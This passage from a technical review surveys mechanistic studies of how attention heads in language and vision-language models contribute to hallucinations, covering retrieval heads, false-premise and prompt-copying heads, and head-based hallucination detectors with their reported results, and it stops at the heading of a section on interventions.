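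Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%. Removing random heads did much less harm. When only the strongest retrieval heads were removed, the models often gave only part of the needle, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. When more were removed, they made up fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

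Removing retrieval heads hurt performance on more realistic tasks too. In a Mistral model, it lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. It also made the model much worse at solving problems step by step, because each step refers back to the question or to earlier steps. It had little effect when the model answered from memory without writing out its reasoning.

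As with the mathematics heads, the fact that removing these heads damages a model does not show that an intact model's errors begin in them. Wu and colleagues argue that the errors do begin there, because retrieval heads were active when the model found the needle and partly or wholly inactive when it did not. But this pattern is partly true by definition. A head counts as copying a token only if the model writes that token, so no head can score on an answer that contains nothing from the needle.

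Wu and colleagues also looked at where the heads attended during failures with no heads masked, which is better evidence. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, as idle heads do. When it gave information from the wrong passage, they were active but attended to that passage. The inactivity could still be a consequence of the error, because a model that has started writing about a bridge has nothing to copy from a sentence about a sandwich. One could test this by forcing the heads to attend to the needle just before the first wrong word and checking whether the answer changes.

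More recent work suggests that a fixed list of retrieval heads is only a rough guide to which heads will copy at a given step. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads were copying at each step as Llama-3.1-8B wrote its answers. On average, about 13 heads were copying at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

They then ran every step twice, first to see which heads were copying and then with those heads removed. This did far more harm than removing the same average number of heads from the top of a fixed list. (The comparison favours the first method, because some heads on a fixed list are idle at any given step.) Other heads started copying in response, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of the top 20 on the fixed list. Retrieval therefore has backups, but they were too weak to replace all the removed heads, and accuracy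 fell from 100% to zero as the number of heads removed per step rose to 20.

The term "retrieval head" also has more than one meaning. *DySCO* (2026) uses heads chosen by how strongly they attend from a question to the relevant context in realistic tasks, whether or not they copy that context word for word. Two studies of retrieval heads in the same model may therefore examine different heads.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, provide evidence that retrieval heads matter for ordinary use of sources. They had a model answer each instruction twice, once intact and once without its retrieval heads, and trained it to prefer the intact model's answer. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a long-text benchmark from 46.4 to 48.7. When other heads were removed instead, the same training raised the score to 47.2. Scores for writing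 answers with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, which is still very low. In Qwen3-8B, where copying is less concentrated in a few heads, targeting retrieval heads worked no better at this length than targeting random ones (45.6 against 45.9).

### Missing knowledge and wrong selection

Many false answers don't involve a source document. A model asked for the capital of France without any text to read, for example, has to rely on memory. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier evidence that this takes two steps. Lower feed-forward layers first add information about France to the residual stream, perhaps including Paris, Lyon and the euro. Upper attention layers then select the fact that answers the question.

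To find out which step had failed, they took the output of each feed-forward layer at the subject of the question and converted it directly into scores for every token in the vocabulary. If the right answer was not among the top 1% of tokens in any layer, they classified the error as missing knowledge, and otherwise as wrong selection.

| Model | Questions answered wrongly | Missing knowledge | Wrong selection |
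|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.3% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 75.2% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 73.4% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The last two columns divide each model's wrong answers between the two types, using a generous cut-off. In Llama-2, an error counts as wrong selection if the right answer is among the top 1% of tokens, or 320 tokens, in at least one of the 32 layers. The right answer could rank that high through a loose association, so some of these errors may be cases in which the model hardly knew the answer.

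However, the two types of error also behaved differently. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject of the question, the model came to favour the right answer in 55% of selection errors but only 14% of missing-knowledge errors. We would expect this if the right answer is close to being chosen in the first case and absent in the second. Yu and colleagues also state that models are less certain when knowledge is missing, but their own averages show slightly more certainty in those cases.

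They then swapped the outputs of single layers between the original runs and noisy runs in which the model leaned towards the right answer. Errors of missing knowledge depended mostly on lower feed-forward layers, and selection errors mostly on upper attention layers just before the answer. Because they swapped each attention layer's output as a whole, the experiment does not show whether a few heads in those layers were responsible.

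Yu and colleagues also trained the models to strengthen the right answer in feed-forward outputs and weaken the wrong one in attention outputs. Llama-2 then answered 47.6% of reworded training questions correctly, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the general account, but it doesn't show how much the change in attention contributed, because the training targeted both attention and feed-forward outputs.

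### When a question contains a false premise

A question that assumes something untrue can lead a model to give a false answer, even about a fact it has learned. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he received the 1921 prize. They used only facts that the models could give when asked directly, yet Llama-2-13B handled only 24.3% of the false-premise questions correctly.

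One study used path patching to find the heads that carried a question's false premise, swapping in outputs from a version of the question that had a placeholder instead of the false detail. A few heads, mostly in the first half of a 7-billion-parameter model, had much larger effects than the rest. Constraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%.

*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* applies a similar method to five models that process images, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The picture might show a cat, for instance, while the question refers to a dog. The study measures how far a model leans towards the false object:

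$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(\text{false object} \mid x) - \log p(\text{true object} \mid x)$$

It then runs the model on the same picture with a neutral question, patches one head's output from that run into the run with the false premise, and averages the change over 256 examples:

$$I_h = \text{average of } \bigl[\mathcal{L}(\text{false premise}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{false premise, head } h \text{ patched})\bigr]$$

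Suppose $\mathcal{L}$ is 1.2 with the false premise. If patching a head lowers it to 0.9, the head scores +0.3 and counts as a driving head, because its original output pushed the model towards the false object. If patching raises $\mathcal{L}$ to 1.4, the head scores −0.2 and counts as a resisting head.

On average across the five models, the driving scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting scores. The resisting effect was more concentrated, with 27.2% of it in the top five heads, compared with 14.0% of the driving effect. If the resisting scores total 100, the top five resisting heads contribute about 27, and the top five driving heads contribute about 21 of the driving total of 151. The strongest heads on the two sides therefore have fairly similar effects, and most of the driving side's advantage comes from its many weaker heads.

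The researchers suggest that this imbalance helps to explain why models accept false premises, but some imbalance is built into the comparison. A false premise makes the false answer more likely than a neutral question does. If the effects of the heads added up and accounted for the whole increase, the driving total would exceed the resisting total by exactly that increase. Separate ratios for questions on which the model accepted the premise and questions on which it did not would be more informative.

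Removing heads gives stronger evidence. Zeroing the resisting heads raised the hallucination rate, and zeroing the driving heads lowered it, while zeroing random heads did not lower it. Zeroing 30 driving and 30 resisting heads together gave rates in between, often close to the original rate or above it, so a small number of resisting heads can offset much of the driving effect. The random heads came from all layers, but the selected heads were mostly in the middle and later ones, so drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected heads would have been a stricter control.

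The researchers identified the driving heads using only questions that named the wrong object. They then tested the effect of removing these heads on questions that assumed a false attribute (such as the wrong colour) or a false relation between objects, and on a separate benchmark. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false premise before and after the heads were removed.

| Model | Wrong object | Wrong attribute | Wrong relation | Separate benchmark |
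|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% | 64.0% → 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% | 44.6% → 39.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% | 94.8% → 76.1% |
| InternVL3 | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% | 94.0% → 75.6% |
| LLaVA | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% | 99.2% → 95.0% |

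The rate fell in every case, so these heads seem to carry false premises in general. But many errors remained, and an answer that no longer follows the premise can still be wrong in another way.

Removing the driving heads all the time would harm answers to ordinary questions, so the researchers designed MACI, an intervention that removes them only when it detects a conflict between the question and the picture. A probe estimates whether there is a conflict from the average output of 40 resisting heads. If its score is above a threshold, MACI zeroes 30 to 64 driving heads, depending on the model. The table gives the results for wrong-object questions and the model's accuracy on matching questions without a false premise.

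| Model | Followed the false premise | Accuracy without a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.8% → 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.5% → 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 44.4% → 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| InternVL3 | 69.0% → 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% |
| LLaVA | 86.4% → 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% |

MACI reduced hallucinations more than the four competing methods did in every model. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points in three models, but by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. The detector may have raised false alarms in these two models, or their driving heads may contribute more to answering ordinary questions correctly.

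The size of the loss also depends on which language model judges the answers. The main results use one judge. With a second, LLaVA lost only 1.5 points, but LLaVA-NeXT lost 3.0. MACI reduced hallucinations in all five models under both judges.

### Heads that repeat the prompt

Some of the heads that spread a false premise may just be copying the user's words. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on pictures of objects that the models could count correctly. Each prompt asked for a description but gave too high a number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. The models usually gave the true count when the picture had up to four objects, but with more than four they increasingly repeated the prompt's number and described objects that were not there.

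The researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its average and recorded how often the model switched to the true count. They then removed the best three heads together in Qwen2-VL and the best ten in each of the other models. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Repeated the false number, intact | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed | Gave the true count, intact → selected heads removed |
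|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Not every avoided error became a correct answer. After the removal, about 20–25% of answers gave neither the false number nor the true one, up from 5–12%.

Removing the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a prompt that gave the wrong colour for an object. The share of answers that accepted the wrong colour fell from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro. Rudman and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction of at least 40%, meaning percentage points. Scores on three more general tests changed by no more than 4 points.

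The tendency to repeat the prompt probably comes from the language model rather than from the parts that process images. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different image components but are built on the same language model. They share five of their top ten heads, including the top two, which are both in the first layer.

The driving heads in the false-premise study were mostly in middle and later layers. The measurement method may explain part of this difference. Path patching usually holds other heads fixed, so it can miss an early head that affects the output through later ones, whereas ablation lets every later layer respond. But Yuan and colleagues also held other heads fixed and still found mostly early heads, so the choice of models and questions probably matters too.

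These heads also copy from the prompt when it is correct. When the prompt gave the correct number as a digit, removing the heads made Janus-Pro less likely to repeat that digit. "Copying heads" is therefore a better description of them than "hallucination heads".

### The balance between image and text

Some heads draw on the image and the text at once. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that models hallucinate when these heads rely too little on the image.

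The method measures how much a head uses the image and the text by comparing its normal output with its output when noise replaces the image, the text or both. Suppose the similarity to the normal output is 0.9 with only the text intact, 0.7 with only the image intact and 0.5 with neither. The text then contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the image 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the image's share is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. The method labels a head a synergy head if neither source clearly dominates compared with other heads. A head can change category while the model writes, so the method reclassifies all heads every ten tokens.

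When the models wrote correct words, the image accounted for 0.43 of the information in synergy heads and the text for 0.54. For hallucinated words, the image accounted for 0.28 and the text for 0.62. The number and strength of heads that use only one source were not strongly related to hallucination.

Their intervention, HEAL, rescales the value vectors to give the image a chosen share. In the example above, HEAL would multiply the image values by 1.5 and the text values by 0.75 to give the image a share of one half. In LLaVA-1.5, HEAL lowered the proportion of image captions that mention an absent object from 51.0% to 36.9%.

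Qin and colleagues say that lowering the image's share causes hallucinations and raising it removes them. Their evidence for the first claim is weak. Apart from example replies, it is only a general quality score, which fell from 72.5 to 72.1 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 76.8 to 75.6 in Qwen2.5-VL when they set the image's share to 0.3. But on captions, the same setting reduced hallucinations, from 51.0% to 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 27.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2.5-VL. Every share they tested between 0.3 and 0.7 helped, so HEAL's benefit cannot come only from giving the image more weight.

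### Whether a head that changes the error rate causes the errors

Suppose that a prompt gives the wrong number of cats in a picture, and that copying heads always raise that number's logit by 2. If the picture shows three cats, the rest of the model raises the logit of the true count by 3, so the model answers correctly. If it shows nine cats, which are harder to count, the rest of the model raises the true count's logit by only 1, and the model repeats the false number. Removing the copying heads corrects the second answer, but they did the same thing in both cases, and the model failed on the second picture because the evidence from the image was weaker.

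Something like this probably happened in the experiment by Rudman and colleagues. They found that the models' confidence in the true count fell at around five objects, about the same point at which the models began to follow the prompt. The copying heads can reasonably be said to cause these errors, in the sense that the errors mostly disappear without those heads. But they may not explain why a model follows one false prompt but not another.

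Patching can be used to answer different questions, depending on which runs are compared. The study of driving and resisting heads patches in outputs from a neutral question about the same picture, so it finds heads that carry the effect of the false premise. To learn why the model accepted the premise, researchers would patch in outputs from a similar case in which it rejected one. Yu and colleagues came closer by comparing wrong answers with noisy runs on the same question in which the model leaned towards the right answer.

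Whether a head's contribution counts as an error also depends on the situation. For example, memory heads and context heads affect which source a model follows, and a head that favours the context helps when the document is right but does harm when the document is wrong.

Finally, a successful intervention does not prove that only the selected heads would work. In the study of driving and resisting heads, repeating the selection on separate halves of the data produced top-30 lists that overlapped by an average of 79.6% for driving heads and 64.7% for resisting heads. About 6 of the 30 driving heads and 11 of the 30 resisting heads therefore changed with the examples used.

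### Causes outside attention

Errors caused by missing knowledge suggest that feed-forward layers can contribute to hallucinations too. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. Changing the activity of these neurons affected how readily the model complied with what users asked or assumed. The neurons already predicted hallucinations before the model was trained as an assistant, so the problem seems to begin in the initial training on text.

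*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested these claims again. The selected neurons did predict hallucinations, and suppressing them changed accuracy more than suppressing random ones did. But they were not uniquely responsible. The selection method uses the same kind of penalty as the Lasso, so it tends to pick only one neuron from a group that behave alike. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets. A search for heads that uses such a penalty could mislead in the same way.

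Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, try to compare attention and feed-forward layers directly. They gave 5,000 questions about films to Llama-2-7B, together with lists of facts that contained the answers. They measured how much the model's attention focused on the facts linking the question directly to the answer, and how similar its internal state was to the supporting facts. They conclude that hallucination is linked more consistently to poor grounding in feed-forward layers than to attention.

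Correct answers correlated only weakly with focused attention (−0.05) and with similarity to the facts (0.15), which account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation. The similarity measure uses the model's state near the end of the network, after both attention and feed-forward layers have contributed to it, so it cannot show that feed-forward layers alone are responsible for the errors. Among answers with low similarity to the facts, 22.2% were hallucinated when attention was spread widely but only 10.9% when it was focused, the opposite of what would be expected if focused attention caused the errors.

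In models that process images, an error can begin before any input reaches the language model's attention heads. Qin and colleagues found that some invented details remained even when they gave the image a large share in the synergy heads. They think the relevant visual information had probably been lost when the model encoded the image or first combined it with the text. If so, adjusting later heads could not recover it.

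## Detecting hallucinations from attention heads

A detector can use any heads that behave differently when an answer is wrong, whether they cause the error, respond to it or react to the same difficult question. The best heads for detecting errors may therefore not be the best ones to remove. MACI, for example, uses the resisting heads to detect a conflict and then zeroes the driving heads.

### How to build a detector

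Most head-based detectors follow the same steps:

1. Have a model answer many questions, and label each answer as correct or hallucinated.
2. Compute one or more numbers for every head while the model processes each answer.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from these numbers.
4. Test the probe on answers that it did not see in training.

In step 2, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far a head's attention is from uniform, meaning equal weight on every token. If the head can attend to $T$ tokens and puts weight $P(x)$ on token $x$, the divergence is

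$$D = \log T + \sum_x P(x)\,\log P(x)$$

If a head divides its attention among four tokens with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is about −0.94 and $\log 4$ is about 1.39, so $D$ is about 0.45. $D$ would be 0 if the weights were equal and about 1.39 if one token had all the weight.

The detector averages $D$ over the tokens of the answer, which gives one number per head. If the head's divergence is 0.45 at the first answer token and 0.95 at the second, its average is 0.70. The probe is a logistic regression with the same penalty as the Lasso, so most heads get a weight of zero. Suppose that only two heads keep non-zero weights, 2 for this head and −1 for another whose average is 0.40, and that the constant $b$ is −0.5. The estimated probability that the answer is correct is then

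$$\sigma(2 \times 0.70 - 1 \times 0.40 - 0.5) = \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$$

The largest possible divergence is $\log T$, so it grows with the length of the text. A head that puts all its weight on one token scores 1.39 among 4 tokens and 6.91 among 1,000. The probe could therefore learn length instead of uncertainty. On one dataset, van Dijk found that answer length alone had a ROC-AUC of 0.36. Reversing the ranking gives 0.64, so short answers were correct noticeably more often than long ones, though van Dijk treated the relationship as only weak. The probe scored about 0.86 on the same dataset, so length is unlikely to explain all of its success.

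### Divergence from uniform attention

Van Dijk tested the method on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the ROC-AUC for each model.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
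| HotpotQA | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the best competing method scored 0.71. Methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree scored about 0.70, and perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer is under the model, scored 0.55. These figures come from an earlier paper, so the answers and labels may differ from those used to test the new method.

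Errors could be associated with either high or low divergence. A model that lacks the answer may spread its attention widely because no token helps, or it may concentrate on a misleading token. In the experiments, very high divergence was more common in wrong answers. The probe can handle both patterns because it learns a separate weight, positive or negative, for each head.

Part of the signal exists before the model starts its answer. Divergence over the question alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 over the answer. The probe may therefore be partly detecting questions that are difficult for the model, which helps to predict errors but not to locate them.

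The study also concludes that the signal is concentrated on factual words, because names made up about 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence. This is weak evidence that names differ from other words, because they made up about two thirds of all the words in the answers, and the extreme group contained only about 15 words.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from later tokens regardless of its content. It is usually the marker at the start of the text, but punctuation marks and spaces can also be sinks. Idle heads can put their attention weight on sinks, and some researchers think sinks also prevent the vectors of different tokens from mixing too much.

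Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe from this behaviour. For each head, it computes the average attention that every token receives from itself and from later tokens. With the tokens numbered from 0 to $T-1$, and $A_{u,i}$ for the weight that token $u$ puts on token $i$, the sink score is

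$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1} A_{u,i}$$

Suppose the text has three tokens. The first can attend only to itself, the second puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the first two, and the third puts 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 on all three. The tokens' sink scores are (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 ≈ 0.83, (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, and 0.2. SinkProbe sorts the scores and keeps the $k$ largest for each head. With $k = 2$, it keeps 0.83 and 0.2, without recording which tokens they belong to.

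The researchers tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers, and a program checked the GSM8K answers. SinkProbe had the highest ROC-AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with scores between 0.76 and 0.90. The table compares it with the best competing method on each dataset for two of the models.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B, SinkProbe | Llama-3.2-3B, best competitor | Mistral-Nemo, SinkProbe | Mistral-Nemo, best competitor |
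|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.837 |
| NQ-Open | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.827 | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.785 | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.811 |
| UMWP | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.876 | 0.866 |

Most of SinkProbe's leads over competing methods are about 0.01 or less. Its reported score is also for the best of nine values of $k$, and some of the competing methods have no such setting to adjust. The small differences are unsurprising, because all the competing methods use attention weights too. One of them computes a quantity that equals the sink score minus a token's attention to itself. The comparison includes no methods based on hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream) or on output probabilities.

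Although most sinks add little to the residual stream, Binkowski and colleagues argue that the probe relies on unusual sinks whose large value vectors do affect the stream. As evidence, they report that in Llama-3.2-3B, the layers the probe relied on most tended to have larger attention outputs for hallucinated answers. This is indirect evidence about individual sinks, and the pattern did not hold in every layer.

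More attention to a sink can also accompany correct output. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama models that wrote long reports and cited a source for each statement. Heads paid more attention to the first token when the citation was correct than when the source did not support the statement. The researchers suggest that models use the sink while combining information from many documents. This result does not directly contradict SinkProbe, which also includes sinks other than the first token. However, a rule such as "high sink attention means hallucination" would fail on citations.

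### Departures from a head's usual sources

In models that process images, a head can divide its attention among four sources: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the image, the user's text and the text the model has already written. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, call a head's average division on correct words its faithful role, and a departure from it a role-break. They measure the departure for each source $s$ as

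$$r_s = \frac{\pi_s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\pi_s$ is the share of attention that the source receives at the current word, and $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that share on correct words. If a head normally gives the image 50% of its attention, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and now gives it 20%, its departure for the image is −3.

The four shares always add up to one, so the final detector replaces them with three log-ratios between sources, such as the image against the system prompt and user's text. A logistic regression then combines the departures of all the heads, with a penalty that shrinks the weights but does not force most of them to zero.

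Wang and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and AMBER also covers attributes and relations. M-HalDetect and COCO-Caption test whether individual parts of a caption match the picture. The table shows the ROC-AUC averaged over the six models.

| Detector based on | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO-Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
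| Departures from roles | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.844 | 0.946 |
| Output vectors of heads | 0.951 | 0.963 | 0.828 | 0.931 |
| Hidden state in the last layer | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.749 | 0.906 |
| Probability of the word | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0.492 | 0.523 |

The role-break detector performed best in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. For the yes/no questions, the researchers supplied both "Yes" and "No" as answers, so the detector was tested on many answers that the model would not have given. A probe given only the supplied answer scored exactly 0.5, so the detector was not simply recognising one of the two words.

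Subtracting a head's usual shares is not what makes the method accurate. A linear probe that uses the departures gives

$$w\,\frac{\pi-\mu}{\sigma} + b = \frac{w}{\sigma}\,\pi + \left(b - \frac{w\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

which is also a linear probe on the original shares, with different weights and a different constant. Wang and colleagues confirmed that using the original shares hardly changed the scores. The roles make the results easier to interpret, but the detector does not need them.

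### How a widespread signal can come from distinct heads

The two studies seem to disagree about specialisation. Van Dijk found a signal spread over many heads, with no selected head common to all four datasets or to all three model families. Wang and colleagues found that each head has a stable role and that averaging over heads discards information.

Both can be true, because heads with different roles can all carry some of the signal. Suppose one head normally gives the image 60% of its attention and another gives it 20%, but both give it 40% when the model hallucinates. Their average is 40% in either case, so averaging removes the signal. A detector that reads the heads separately could use either one, and would lose little if the other were missing.

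The results fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues averaged the source shares within each layer instead of keeping the heads separate, the mean ROC-AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.839 on COCO-Caption and from 0.965 to 0.901 on POPE. Averaging also gives the probe fewer values, which could explain some of the drop. They then kept the number of values the same but shuffled them among the heads. For captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, this lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.913 to 0.796, so it matters which head each value comes from.

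The signal was spread across many heads. The 10% of heads with the largest departures accounted for only 21% to 33% of the total squared departure, depending on the model and task. Using only the middle half of the layers lowered the average ROC-AUC by at most about 0.01 on each benchmark.

Van Dijk tested the same question by deleting heads from the detector's inputs while leaving them in the model. Deleting the 50 heads with the largest weights raised the ROC-AUC on TriviaQA from 0.858 to 0.872, so other heads evidently carried much the same information. The heads may not be duplicates, because two heads can react to the same difficult question while performing different functions.

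The lack of overlap between datasets is weaker evidence than it seems. As in the search for hallucination neurons, the Lasso penalty may have kept only one of several heads that carry similar information, and a different one for each dataset. In Mistral-7B, the probe still selected one head, L31H2, on three of the four datasets. The lack of overlap between model families is even weaker evidence, because van Dijk compared heads by layer and number, and head numbers are arbitrary.

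The roles are also stable within one model and one task, where Wang and colleagues found almost identical average shares in random halves of the data. They did not show that a head keeps its role on a different task. Between POPE and captions, more attention to the image suggested a correct answer in one and a hallucinated answer in the other. A role here describes only where a head attends, so a head can have a distinctive role even if no ability depends on it.

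Wang and colleagues also tested divergence from uniform attention in their own setup. Its ROC-AUC averaged about 0.90 over all models and benchmarks, compared with 0.93 for the source-based detector. How sharply a head focuses is therefore informative, but knowing which source it focuses on helps. Hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions fell into three groups. In one, heads relied unusually heavily on the image, in another they relied on it unusually little, and in the third they relied unusually heavily on the model's own text. A single measure of focus could miss these differences.

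### Correlation, labels and new data

None of the three studies shows that the detected attention patterns cause hallucinations. Wang and colleagues point out that a role-break could be a cause, a consequence or a partial attempt to correct the error. Restoring a head's usual attention just before the wrong word would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

A detector's quality also depends on its labels. Van Dijk labelled most answers by matching text, which can mark a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unexpected. Binkowski and colleagues excluded answers that were too long or that GPT-4.1 could not verify, which removed about a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on HaluEvalQA. A detector in real use would also have to handle such answers.

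Even an accurate label may describe only one of several answers that a model could give. If a model answers a question correctly in six out of ten attempts, a single attempt may be labelled "correct" although the risk of error is 40%. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) therefore trained probes to predict the error rate over ten answers from the hidden states of the question, before the model wrote anything. For Gemma on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, training on the error rate raised the ROC-AUC from 0.732 to 0.780. The gains were smaller in most other cases, and probes that also used the answer did not gain consistently.

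A detector that scores well on held-out answers from one dataset may not work on another. Van Dijk leaves testing across datasets to future work, and the main results for SinkProbe and the role-break detector also come from training and testing on the same dataset. A probe could learn how wrong answers in a particular dataset are usually written. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found in *FlashAttention with Statistics* that a simple classifier given only the words of the answer reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84 on the unfiltered HaluBench dataset. Without the sources to check the answers against, it must have relied on patterns in the wording.

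Some evidence suggests that head-based signals can transfer to new data. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) weighted each head by how clearly its score separated the two classes in one dataset. Across seven models, the weighted sum was the most stable of the paper's signals on data unlike the training data. A new model would still need its own head weights, since even retraining the same design can change which heads do what.

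A detector with a good ROC-AUC can also raise many false alarms. The best detector that Dassen and colleagues built for Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.737 and caught 69% of the hallucinated citations, but two thirds of the citations it flagged were correct.

### Hidden states and output probabilities

A probe on the residual stream can combine information from many heads and from feed-forward layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared such probes with attention entropy, averaged over the heads of a layer, on the same data. Across three models and four datasets, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000 for the probes and from 0.489 to 0.941 for attention entropy, which did best when the prompt included the relevant facts.

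This comparison favours hidden states, because the probes were trained on thousands of values while the attention score was a single untrained average. The study also used at most 400 items per dataset and supplied the answers instead of letting the models write them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used similar pairs of correct and wrong answers and reached 0.952 with a simple logistic regression on hidden states. Results may be lower on answers that models write themselves.

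The comparison by Wang and colleagues probably has the opposite bias, in favour of the role-break detector. Their hidden-state probe used the last layer, whereas Aiersilan found that the best layers for ordinary text were usually nearer the middle. A probe on those layers might have reduced or removed the detector's lead.

On TriviaQA, van Dijk's detector scored 0.835 for Llama-3.2-3B, slightly below the 0.850 that an earlier paper reported for hidden states. On TruthfulQA, it scored 0.906, compared with 0.823 in the earlier paper. However, van Dijk's models only had to choose a letter, while the earlier figure probably comes from written answers.

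Output probabilities require the least extra computation of any signal, since the model already produces them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, they worked fairly well for yes/no answers but no better than chance on M-HalDetect's captions. A model can give a high probability to a word that fits the sentence even if the object it names is not in the picture.

Attention features can also be combined with other signals. Volodichev and colleagues had small Qwen3 models read a source and another model's answer, then trained probes on the small models' internal values. This method can check answers from a commercial model whose attention weights are not public. Adding attention features significantly improved the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of hallucinations caught, in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, and did not significantly lower it in any.

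The benefit varied widely. With the smallest model, adding seven attention features to 64 hidden-state features raised F1 from 0.557 to 0.637 on questions from RAGTruth, but only from 0.697 to 0.698 on HaluBench.

Reading attention weights normally requires storing a large table for every head. For a layer of 32 heads, these tables take up about a gigabyte for a 4,000-token text, and their size quadruples when the text doubles in length. Volodichev and colleagues avoided storing the tables by computing the required statistics in small blocks. For Qwen3-8B, collecting the statistics that five published detectors use added 16% to the processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

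## Reducing hallucinations and errors by changing heads

A detector can warn that an answer may be wrong, but it does not correct it. JuICE and MACI try to correct answers by changing what some heads contribute while the model writes. Other methods push the outputs of selected heads in a direction associated with true answers, move the model away from the predictions of a damaged copy of itself, or permanently remove heads that interfere with a task. Most of these methods raise the score on the test they were designed for, but their effects on other tests vary widely.

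### Pushing heads towards true answers

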